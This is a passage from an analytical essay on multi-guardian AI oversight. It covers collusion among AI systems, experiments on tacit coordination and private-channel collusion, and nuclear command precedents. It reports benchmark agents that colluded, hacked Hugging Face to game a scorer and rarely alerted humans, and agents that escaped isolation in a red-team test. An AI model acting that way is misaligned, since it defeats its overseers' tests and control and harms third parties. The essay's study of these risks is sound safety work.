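| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the scheme | Depends on the agreement rule |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Depends on who builds them |
| Free communication | Narrow, limited channels | They must share some evidence |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Repeated and mostly visible |
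| Everyone knows these circumstances | Participants lack strategic knowledge | They would probably know |

Drexler thinks good engineering tends to produce conditions that disrupt collusion, even when that isn't its aim. A designer who wants reliable answers will naturally use several different systems to propose them and others to criticise them, and any one critic might expose a deception. A fixed model that treats each question as new also has no history of cooperation to build on.

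That description fits A, B and C poorly. Drexler imagines AI systems that answer questions, humans who choose between plans, and specialised AI agents that each carry out part of a plan. Guardians would watch the world continuously, remember how the others had voted, and take drastic action themselves. His argument supports using several AI systems as advisers more strongly than it supports giving them joint power.

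A critic replying to Drexler on a discussion forum imagined 20 entities much smarter than any human, all of which would do better by cooperating with one another than by betraying one another. The critic thought it arrogant to expect people to devise a set-up in which the entities chose betrayal, since each could simulate the others and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not a general appeal to smart entities.

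Part of the disagreement is about what each side has to prove. Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. But people deciding whether to give guardians power over borders need to know whether theirs works. The critic accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what good they would do in the months before stronger ones arrived. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could help people plan and build defences in advance, so that stronger systems could do little. This would reduce *G* as well as *q*, and it may be the more dependable half of his strategy.

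*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a companion page to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that AIs will collude once they are "smart enough to matter". Its analogy is a city of sociopaths, divided into factions and governed by a few children. The children reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure chest that the rewards come from. The same problem affects *R* in the formula, because a reward for reporting gives little incentive to guardians that could seize something better.

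The analogy assumes that every AI in the city is hostile. That is the first premise of the argument for collusion, so the analogy gives no reason to believe it. The page also claims that adding AIs is unlikely to help anyone who can't get good work from one. This is too sweeping for honest mistakes, since a second guardian can catch errors it doesn't share. The claim is stronger for deliberate deception, because a watcher must be clever enough to recognise another AI's tricks, and people then have to worry about whether the watcher will betray them too.

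Drexler's claim that large numbers make collusion harder also has an exception. Adding guardians makes colluding to approve an action harder only if the number of approvals needed also rises. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small because a large circle gives a plotter more people to recruit from. Suppose each guardian is 10 per cent likely to be willing to collude, independently of the others. If a scheme needs all of three guardians, the chance that they are all willing is 0.1 per cent. If it needs any three of 20, the chance that enough are willing is about 32 per cent.

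Drexler concedes that copies given the same input will "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same answer, which may be deceptive. Copies given different inputs might also support one another's deceptions. He therefore says that designers must, for some purposes, treat several copies as a single source of information.

He still thinks that some restrictions can work on copies. They cannot coordinate on anything that depends on fresh shared knowledge if they have no way to communicate, or time their moves if they have no common clock. Auditors can also restart a copy from a saved state many times to see how it behaves in different situations. This last measure would suit guardians, but the first two would not suit them well, because a guardian needs the time of day to meet a six-hour deadline and all three guardians need up-to-date information about the same laboratory.

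### Coordinating without a message

Experiments on today's language models can test parts of these arguments, although the models are far less capable than guardians would be. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models coordinate when they cannot communicate. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are choices people make because they stand out. For example, if two people win a prize for naming the same number between 1 and 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100.

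Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions with no right answer. Researchers had previously put the same questions to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. Some instructions were just to pick an option, some were to guess what a partner would choose, and some were to coordinate. The main measure was based on the chance that two randomly selected players would choose the same option.

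When told just to pick, the models matched one another more often than the humans did. When told to guess or coordinate, they remained competitive with humans on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Asking them for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above. More time to reason did not reliably help and sometimes made them worse.

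Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. This result supports the second premise more strongly for copies and closely related models than for guardians from different developers.

The models were not scheming against anyone, so the experiment measured coordination and not collusion. Their task was also harder in one respect than the one guardians would face, because a guardian that wants to support a wrongful action has only two votes to choose from. Choosing when to begin a joint takeover would be more like choosing a number between 1 and 100, and guardians might settle on an obvious moment, such as the first time people gave them control of an entire region.

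### A private channel between two agents

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion more directly. They gave teams of AI agents shared tasks, such as transferring hospital patients, allocating software repairs and scheduling meetings. All the agents talked on one public channel, and in some runs two of them also had a private one.

Nakamura and colleagues measured each agent's regret, which is how much better it could have done by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. If the pair with the private channel had less regret than the rest of the team, it had gained an advantage. Another AI model read the conversations and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

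They tested 19 models in two ways. In the unprompted version, the two agents had only their ordinary cooperative instructions. In the prompted version, the agents were instructed to maximise their joint reward.

| Effect of the private channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

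The unprompted result is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1 per cent of the time, so the prompted result is much harder to attribute to chance. This rough check ignores the size of the changes.

The unprompted messages could also be innocent. In one example, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. Two agents with an extra channel might do better than the rest of the team just because they can communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. Most of their teams consisted of copies of one model, so the audit provides little evidence about mixed groups.

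Other parts of the audit apply more clearly to guardians. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made choices that did not benefit them, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. An inspector who checks only the messages or only the actions would miss some cases. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources reached their hidden aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. Guardians with power over airports and laboratories would have a similar advantage.

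Colluders also influenced honest agents, whose belief in a false claim about a colleague usually rose roughly in line with the number of colluders repeating it. If A and B told C the same lie about the laboratory, C might take their agreement as confirmation. Reading the private channel and checking claims against shared records both significantly reduced the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

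In July 2026, AI agents coordinated on a much larger scale without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

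For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

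About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The incident is therefore mostly evidence about copies of one model. It meets the definition of collusion in one important respect, because OpenAI wanted separate results and the agents worked together in ways that kept the results from being separate.

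#### How many agents declined

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. At most 53 did not, but Wijk and colleagues do not say how many refused and how many were busy with something else. They describe one agent that stayed out entirely because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

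When a colleague found a way to email the owner of some restricted data and asked the board for consent or a veto, a third agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The colleague obeyed, but both agents were using a system they had no right to use.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. One warned about an exposed key, but it did so on the message board, where the other agents were.

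These counts have a wide margin of error. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no instance of it. A guardian that audits a copy of itself may likewise be too ready to accept the copy's account of what it did.

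#### Sacrifice and vetoes among the agents

The agents often made sacrifices to help the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of completing their tasks but would give the others information. One agent with much of its budget left hesitated to end its run, but agreed after others urged it to. Punishing one member might not deter a group like this. But the agents' willingness to make sacrifices had limits. The agent that first proposed planting a device to study the scorer removed its own shortly before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its score too high.

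The agents also invented rules for reaching agreement. They could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. One waited for objections before replacing another agent's missing file. A second agent put a riskier proposal to the board, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. After some cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

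This resembles the mechanisms people would want guardians to have, but here they mostly served aims OpenAI had not approved. A veto protects people only if someone who holds it is willing to use it on their behalf.

#### Why these agents are imperfect evidence about guardians

The agents were trying to score well on a test that included impossible problems, so they shared a reason to cheat before they met. Nobody had asked them to protect people or watch one another, and their instructions included no obvious way to report misconduct. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that their training had rewarded collaboration with other agents in some settings. Guardians trained in oversight and given a direct line to a human authority might behave quite differently.

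The agents also coordinated badly at times, overwriting one another's work and arguing about who had caused the damage. More capable guardians might coordinate better. The 90 per cent figure covers only agents already on the board, many of which had come looking for a way to cheat, so it does not measure how likely a randomly chosen AI would be to join a conspiracy.

### Peer oversight and separate boxes

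One way to guard against collusion is to have more overseers than could collude. If at most *k* would collude, at least one of *k* + 1 overseers is honest, and the group is safe if that overseer notices the wrongdoing and can stop it.

For guardians, this means requiring at least *k* + 1 approvals, so that *k* colluders cannot act alone. The colluders might also refuse to approve a necessary action, so the group needs at least *k* + 1 honest guardians to approve it, which makes at least 2*k* + 1 members in total. If the honest guardians make no mistakes, a rule requiring two approvals from three guardians can withstand one colluder, and a rule requiring three from five can withstand two, whether the colluders try to act alone or block a necessary action.

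The calculation depends on *k*, the maximum number of guardians that would collude, and nobody can set that limit for copies. If one copy would join a scheme and the others would reason the same way, *k* is the size of the whole group, and adding another copy adds another colluder. With guardians from different developers, a limit of one or two might be reasonable, but people would have to justify it by studying how each guardian behaves, not just by counting companies.

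The "multi-box" proposal relies on isolation instead. People would keep several superintelligences apart, question each one and compare the answers. The proposal assumes that isolated and diverse systems cannot sustain a joint deception. Police use the same method when they question suspects in separate rooms. Suspects who cannot consult one another can still agree by telling the truth, but to agree on a lie they would have to invent the same story independently.

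The method works better on detailed questions. If three isolated liars each chose at random from 100 equally tempting lies, all three would tell the same lie only once in 10,000 tries. If they were asked only whether the laboratory was dangerous, they would have just one lie to tell. People should therefore ask each guardian which employee was involved, which samples were missing and when the filters stopped. Even then, a disagreement would not prove that anyone was lying, because honest guardians can weigh uncertain evidence differently.

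Copies also fail this test, because given the same question and records, they are likely to invent the same employee and missing samples. Even different models may settle on whichever lie stands out, as they settled on the option that stood out in the coordination experiments. Questioning them about different details would help only where people could check whether the answers were consistent.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but more than a thousand of them found one another. Guardians would be even harder to isolate, because they must observe and act in the same world. If one guardian turned off the power to a building, another could see that, and the timing alone might carry a message. It would be more realistic to isolate guardians only while they record their first votes.

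### Borrowing measures against human collusion

Governments and companies have long dealt with people who collude, and several of their methods might work on guardians. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses. Each member fears that another will confess first, so they race to confess. Guardians from different developers might have the same fear, but copies of the same AI probably would not, because a copy that had decided to keep quiet could expect the others to have decided the same. The offer must also be worth something to a guardian, and somebody outside the group must be able to keep the promise of leniency and carry out the threat of punishment.

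Banks and auditors rotate staff so that a dishonest employee cannot keep the same accomplice. With AI guardians, people could go further and draw the voters at random for each case. Suppose three voters were drawn from ten different guardians, two of which were colluding, and any two of the three could approve an action. The colluders would be drawn together in only one case in 15 on average. They could wait for such a case but could not choose which one it was, and a scheme that needed several votes in a row would rarely succeed. However, people would need ten capable and different guardians, when even three might be hard to find.

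Employers also test staff with staged temptations. Overseers could send A a message that appeared to come from B and proposed a joint deception, then see whether A reported it. A failure would reveal something important, but a guardian that passed might be honest or might have recognised the test. Frequent tests would still help, because a guardian that received a real proposal could never be sure it was not another test. That uncertainty lowers *q*, even among copies, as long as they cannot tell a genuine message from a forged one. But the tests would also teach guardians to distrust real warnings from one another, which could delay their response when the laboratory was about to release something.

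## Decisions faster than human review

Many of the safeguards described so far, such as sending human inspectors, take time. Whether A, B and C can afford this depends on three durations:

- how long the threat leaves, from the first evidence to the last moment when protective action would still work;
- how long the guardians need to agree;
- how long a person needs to check their conclusion.

People can review a decision only if the vote, the review and the action fit into the time the threat leaves. Suppose A, B and C vote within a minute, a human panel needs two hours to go through the evidence, and disabling the laboratory takes half an hour. Together, these steps take just over two and a half of the six hours. If the threat left only ten minutes, the panel could not do its work. Faster guardians would hardly help, because cutting their vote from one minute to one second would give the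 panel only 59 more seconds.

Somebody could still press an approval button in those ten minutes, but they would only be confirming that the guardians had voted, not that their decision was right.

### The minutes left to a president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how the United States would spend the half-hour flight of a Russian land-based missile if the President chose to fire back before it landed.

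| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine |
| 4 to 9 | Warning teams report how confident they are, and officers contact the President |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the options |
| 10 to 17 | The President deliberates while ground radars confirm the attack |
| 17 to 20 | The President gives the order, and the Pentagon authenticates and sends it |
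| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The crews' part takes about two minutes, including everything that two officers do together. The second key adds little time because the second officer doesn't deliberate. A second guardian would have to make its own judgement, which is more like what the President does in his seven minutes in Blair's timeline.

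The President may have less than seven minutes to decide. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the President would have two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Senior advisers are supposed to join the call, but Blair says they sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. A critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive, accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

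These figures apply to launching under attack. In other situations, leaders may have days or weeks to decide, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

### False alarms from 1979 to 1983

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, William Odom, a White House military assistant, joined an emergency call. One of three radars on the American west coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that it was chilling to wonder what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered calling Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Two senators who investigated such alarms, Hart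 and Goldwater (1980), reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. The system displayed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the details. Within a minute, officers at other command posts had noticed signs that the attack was not real. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A conference of officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

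By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the President's airborne command post, without the President on board. Kimball (2019) says that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command had sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that other command posts showed no missiles at first. Twelve minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed. The conference assessing the alert ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

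The doubt began much earlier than that. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. A faulty chip was putting 2s in place of zeros. The same fault caused another alarm on 6 June, which lasted 17 minutes.

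Doubt about the attack may have reached the White House later than it reached officers closer to the sensors. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints a story that Brzezinski told Robert Gates, a colleague who later ran the CIA. Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive placed this call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits better because the November alarm came in the morning.

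Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that monitored the satellites, did not pass the alert to his superiors. Forden quotes him in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* as explaining that people don't start a war "with only five missiles". The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames. Forden thinks the incident probably lasted less than ten minutes.

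### What the waiting achieved

Delay and human doubt helped in these incidents mainly because officers could compare the warning with a second kind of evidence. American satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, while radars track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater call this cross-check a fundamental part of the system's design.

In November 1979 and June 1980, the second kind of evidence was available almost at once. A computer could have compared it with the false displays in a fraction of a second, so fast guardians can keep that protection if their designers make them do the comparison. In October 1979, however, officers became confident partly because the expected time of impact passed without an impact, and a faster guardian would still have had to wait for that evidence.

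Petrov had only the satellite warnings, and he doubted them because such a small attack made no sense. A capable AI guardian might reason the same way, but this reasoning worked only because the false attack was small. Forden thinks that hundreds of false launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire its own missiles.

How close these alarms came to causing war is disputed. Hart and Goldwater insist that the June 1980 alarms did not bring the United States close to war, because people evaluated the data correctly. The National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan's argument that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a political crisis, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Brown also had the opposite worry, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

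The risk of a wrongful action also grows with the number of alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none of the detections was an attack. Suppose three guardians had voted immediately on 147 false suspicions, each wrongly approving action 1 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier. If any two could act and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful action would be about 4 per cent, or about 17 per cent if they shared a tenth of their errors.

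A compulsory wait would expose some false suspicions before the guardians acted on them. Let *x* be the share of false suspicions that a wait exposes, and *w* the share of the action's benefit that it gives up when the suspicion is true. In the pathogen example, the action prevents 50 times as much harm as it causes. If the guardians would otherwise act at once, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *x* > 50 × *p* × *w*,

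where *p* is again the probability that the suspicion is true. If *p* is 10 per cent and an hour's wait exposes half of all false suspicions, the wait is worthwhile as long as it gives up less than 9 per cent of the benefit. How much it gives up depends almost entirely on the threat.

### Minutes, weeks and years

| Threat | Time in which action still helps | What a day's wait would cost |
|---|---|---|
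| AI-run cyberattack | Minutes or less for some steps | Possibly everything |
| Engineered pathogen | Hours before a release, weeks after it | Everything before a release, less after it |
| Large asteroid | Usually years | Almost nothing |

#### Cyberattacks

Even human intruders can be very quick. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that criminals took an average of 48 minutes, and in the fastest case 51 seconds, to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network.

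AI increases the number of steps an attacker can take in that time. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, at its peak making thousands of requests, often several a second. People stepped in at only four to six important points in each campaign. Claude also made up some results, so the attackers had to check them. This account comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own product, and outsiders can verify little of it.

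The agents that attacked Hugging Face posted at least one message or file every nine seconds on average. A person reading them as they appeared would have fallen behind almost immediately.

However, an attack with fast steps can still be slow. Both operations lasted days, and defenders could have stopped them at many points. A person loses the chance to intervene only when one quick step does irreversible damage, such as wiping a hospital's records and their backups. An analysis from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, warns that AI's speed could outpace human judgement in a nuclear crisis unless states build in buffers, human overrides and ways to extend the time for decisions. It cites a 1960 warning that human control might be "nullified by the slowness of our actions".

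#### Pathogens

A, B and C have six hours because they learned of the plan late. Making the pathogen would probably have taken months, so earlier evidence might have given people plenty of time to review it.

The time left to respond after a release depends on how the disease spreads. If cases doubled every three days, waiting one day to close the region's borders would mean about 26 per cent more cases, and waiting a week would mean five times as many. A few hours of human review would therefore add relatively few cases, and it might prevent a needless closure. But an infection can go unnoticed at first. Smallpox, for example, takes one to three weeks to cause symptoms, so much of that time might be gone before the first alarm.

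#### Asteroids

Astronomers can often predict an asteroid's path years ahead. In December 2024 they discovered 2024 YR4, which is roughly 60 metres across and could destroy a city but not humanity. By 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance of it hitting Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent. Within a week, further observations had reduced that estimate to almost zero. A guardian that had launched a spacecraft when the estimate peaked in February would have gained very little by acting so quickly.

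Some asteroids arrive undetected, as a small one did over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, so guardians would have no chance to vote on a response.

### Would human consent usually be fast enough?

Most threats that could destroy humanity seem to develop slowly enough for people to approve each protective action. An asteroid leaves years to respond, a pandemic takes weeks to spread, and even a nuclear crisis usually leaves more than a few minutes. On this view, guardians don't need the power to act without human approval.

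This is right about many actions, especially the most drastic ones. Closing a region's borders for a month is unlikely to be so urgent that officials can't spend an hour on the decision. A rule that people must consent whenever time allows would remove much of the danger of multiple guardians, and a fast machine vote could leave more time for human review.

But a slow threat can leave little time to decide if the evidence arrives late, as the pathogen case shows. People may also lack time because guardians raise too many alarms. If a panel needs two hours to review each suspicion and guardians raise 20 a day, one panel would face 40 hours of work each day. The panel could ask for short summaries, but the guardians might write them, and people under pressure may accept them too readily. Shanahan calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and says it is a particular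 danger when time is short and the facts are unclear.

People can also lengthen the time available by preparing for the threat. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, suggest four ways to relieve the pressure on a president:

- get warning earlier;
- use the available time better, for instance by training advisers;
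- make waiting less costly, for instance with forces that can survive an attack;
- give up the option of using nuclear weapons quickly.

They reject the last of these because they think the option helps to deter attacks. Reducing the harm from waiting may be the most useful approach for guardians. A hospital with offline backups loses less if it waits for a human decision, and so does a country with stocks of vaccines and protective masks. These measures also help if the guardians never agree.

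The objection therefore leaves fairly few cases in which guardians might have to act before anyone can check them, mostly fast cyberattacks and threats discovered at the last moment. In those cases the guardians must also be able to agree in time.

### When one guardian does not answer

Suppose ten minutes remain and two of three guardians must approve disabling the laboratory. A has voted for it, B has voted against it, and C has not answered. A cannot tell whether C is still reading the evidence, has broken down, or is staying silent to block the action, or whether somebody has cut C's connection.

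Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the early 1980s. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that under certain conditions no procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach a common decision, even if at most one of them stops working. The conditions are:

- every message to a working computer eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it may take;
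- there is no limit on how slowly a computer may work, and the computers cannot use clocks to detect a breakdown;
- each computer follows fixed rules, without making random choices;
- a broken computer simply stops, without warning and without sending false messages.

A successful procedure would have to ensure that working computers always reached a decision eventually, that they never reached different decisions, and that yes and no were both possible outcomes.

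The proof starts by finding a set of starting votes that could lead to either decision. Suppose the group decides no when all three guardians start with no, and yes when all three start with yes. If the starting votes change from no to yes one at a time, the decision must switch when one guardian's vote changes, say C's. But if C breaks down before sending anything, A and B have no information about its vote, so they must decide the same way whether it was no or yes. For at least one of those two votes, then, the decision depends on whether C's messages get through.

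Fischer, Lynch and Paterson then show that an unlucky series of delays can keep the group in this undecided state forever. Whenever delivering one message would settle the outcome, delivering others first can leave it open.

The proof rules out a guarantee of agreement, but in practice groups of computers routinely agree. If they can make random choices, the chance that they stay undecided forever can fall to zero. If delays have a known limit, the group can treat a computer that misses it as broken. Guardians with clocks and a six-hour deadline would not exactly meet the theorem's conditions. But A can learn from its clock only that C has not answered in time, so the rule must still specify what C's silence means.

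#### Silence as yes or as no

In the example, A's yes vote and C's silence approve the action if silence counts as yes. If silence counts as no, B's refusal and C's silence block it. To see how often this matters, suppose each guardian independently fails to answer 2 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the same independent errors as before.

| Approvals needed | Silence counts as | Wrongful action | Failure to act |
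|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | Yes | 0.26% | 0.7% |
| Two of three | No | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| Three of three | Yes | 0.003% | 14.0% |
| Three of three | No | 0.0001% | 19.3% |

Under the two-of-three rule, counting a guardian's silence as yes makes wrongful actions about nine times as common, while counting it as no doubles the failures to act. Both figures assume that guardians fall silent by chance, and under that assumption neither change looks disastrous.

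An attacker can choose which guardians to silence. If silence counts as yes, cutting C's connection has the same effect as persuading C to approve everything. Cutting off both B and C would get the action approved even if A voted against it. If silence counts as no, someone planning a release could block all protective action by cutting off two guardians, or just one if all three must agree.

The Minuteman timer offers a partial solution, because a crew's silence lets an aircraft take over but does not count as a launch order. Similarly, a reserve guardian could take over C's vote if C failed to respond. The decision would still need the same number of actual approvals, but an attacker who had corrupted the reserve would have a reason to silence C.

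Guardians could also send one another a short signal every few seconds to show they were still working. If C's signals continued but no vote came, A would know that C was slow or unwilling, not cut off. That would at least help people decide whether to repair C's connection or ask for its reasons.

The meaning of silence could also depend on the action. Silence might count as no for closing the region's borders, but as yes for sealing the laboratory for an hour, as long as at least one guardian had voted for the seal. Where silence counts as yes, the guardians must have enough time to object. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then treated their silence as permission.

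### Deciding in advance

Nuclear states have dealt with short deadlines partly by making decisions beforehand. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved an advance authorisation that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons without a further order from him if an attack cut them off from him or left no time to consult him. Detailed instructions followed in 1959.

In January 1961, soon after becoming Kennedy's national security adviser, Bundy warned him that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President, even if the cause was a communications fault at either end.

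Eisenhower gave commanders the authority to fire nuclear weapons, which is different from the physical ability to fire them. According to Narang, every nuclear state hands over that ability at some point. In the early Cold War, for example, American bomber crews on airborne alert could physically have dropped their weapons without permission. Narang's claim is almost bound to be true, since a president doesn't personally fire missiles, so it is more useful to ask when a state hands over the ability.

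Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, compares three times at which a state can delegate authority over its nuclear weapons. A state that delegates in peacetime can respond quickly but always runs some risk of accidental or unauthorised use. One that delegates late in a crisis reduces those risks, but an enemy's first strike may destroy its ability to retaliate. One that delegates early in a crisis is safer in peacetime but loosens its control just as tension and uncertainty grow.

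People could face the same choice with guardians. They might always allow A, B and C to act on certain threats, allow it only after declaring an emergency, or keep the final decision themselves until communications fail. Declaring an emergency takes time and could tip off the culprit, though it seems like a sensible compromise. For a cyberattack that takes minutes, people would have to grant permission before it began.

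A rule written in advance for the laboratory might allow any two guardians to seal the building for an hour if an air sensor and a separate pressure gauge both show a leak and the staff do not answer within ten minutes. People would make most of the judgments beforehand, without a deadline, and could test the rule against past alarms. In November 1979, a rule that relied on a single display would have allowed action, but also requiring confirmation from a satellite or radar would have prevented it.

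Rules written in advance cover only the cases people foresee. A rule about air leaks would not cover an employee who carried a vial out in a coat pocket. If the drafters added a clause for "any comparable danger", the guardians would again be judging for themselves. Anyone who learned the exact conditions could also avoid meeting them, or fake them to make the guardians shut down a rival's laboratory.

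Advance rules can also stay in force after the conditions that justified them have changed. A sensor that was reliable when people wrote the rule may later become easy to deceive, and a laboratory may move its dangerous work to another building. Giving each permission an expiry date would force people to reconsider it, but the guardians' powers might then lapse just because people missed a meeting. Setting a shorter term for drastic actions and a longer one for brief, reversible actions would make accidental lapses less likely for the permissions that would do the least harm if they became outdated.

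## Who holds the codes

If permissions expire, somebody has to renew them, and whoever renews them can also refuse. In nuclear forces, this job belongs to people far from the weapons, who make and keep the codes and decide when to release them. If A, B and C depended on a code in the same way, an outsider who held it could stop them even when all three agreed.

### Why a coded lock works

According to Wiese, the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman missile. Submarine crews also need a code from outside to launch, and bomber crews need one to use their bombs or cruise missiles.

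The warhead has a similar separation inside it. The Department of Defense often lets the weapon store the flight signal for one stronglink, but never the signal for human intent. The weapon can therefore supply the flight signal itself, but the intent signal must come from outside.

Some of the unlocking codes may be closer to the weapons than this suggests. Lewis and Tertrais report that the codes are on sealed cards, some at Strategic Command's headquarters and some with the units.

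The lock also works because a warhead is passive. It isn't trying to explode, and it can't guess its code or bargain with an officer for it. The only opponents are people, such as a thief or a rogue officer, who have to reach the weapon and defeat the lock before anyone stops them. If they get hold of a weapon, the Department of Defense requires its forces to take "any and all actions necessary" to regain control.

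### When the locked thing can reason

Nuclear states have long worried about the people who handle their weapons. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of who has had custody of American nuclear weapons, examines civilian control over three parties: the president, who has the legal authority to order their use; senior officers whom a president has authorised to use them without further approval; and junior officers who have physical control of them. Codes help because someone who has a weapon cannot use it without the code.

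Codes restrain junior officers, even though officers can reason, bargain and scheme, because a nuclear explosion requires a nuclear weapon and the weapon is locked. Codes would restrain an AI guardian less, because it could disable a laboratory in many ways.

Engineers might put a coded lock on the controls for the laboratory's power supply. Without the code, guardian A could still phone the electricity company and report a gas leak, send the staff a false evacuation order, find a flaw in the software of a nearby substation, or pay someone to cut a cable. The code protects only one channel, and a channel that nobody had thought of would have no lock. If 20 channels led to the same result, and each had a lock that held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 20 would hold only 82 per cent of the time.

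Today's AI agents are far weaker than guardians would be, but they already find such channels. In autumn 2026 OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its own research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI added that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Because OpenAI had told the agents to escape, the test doesn't show whether they would try to without being told.

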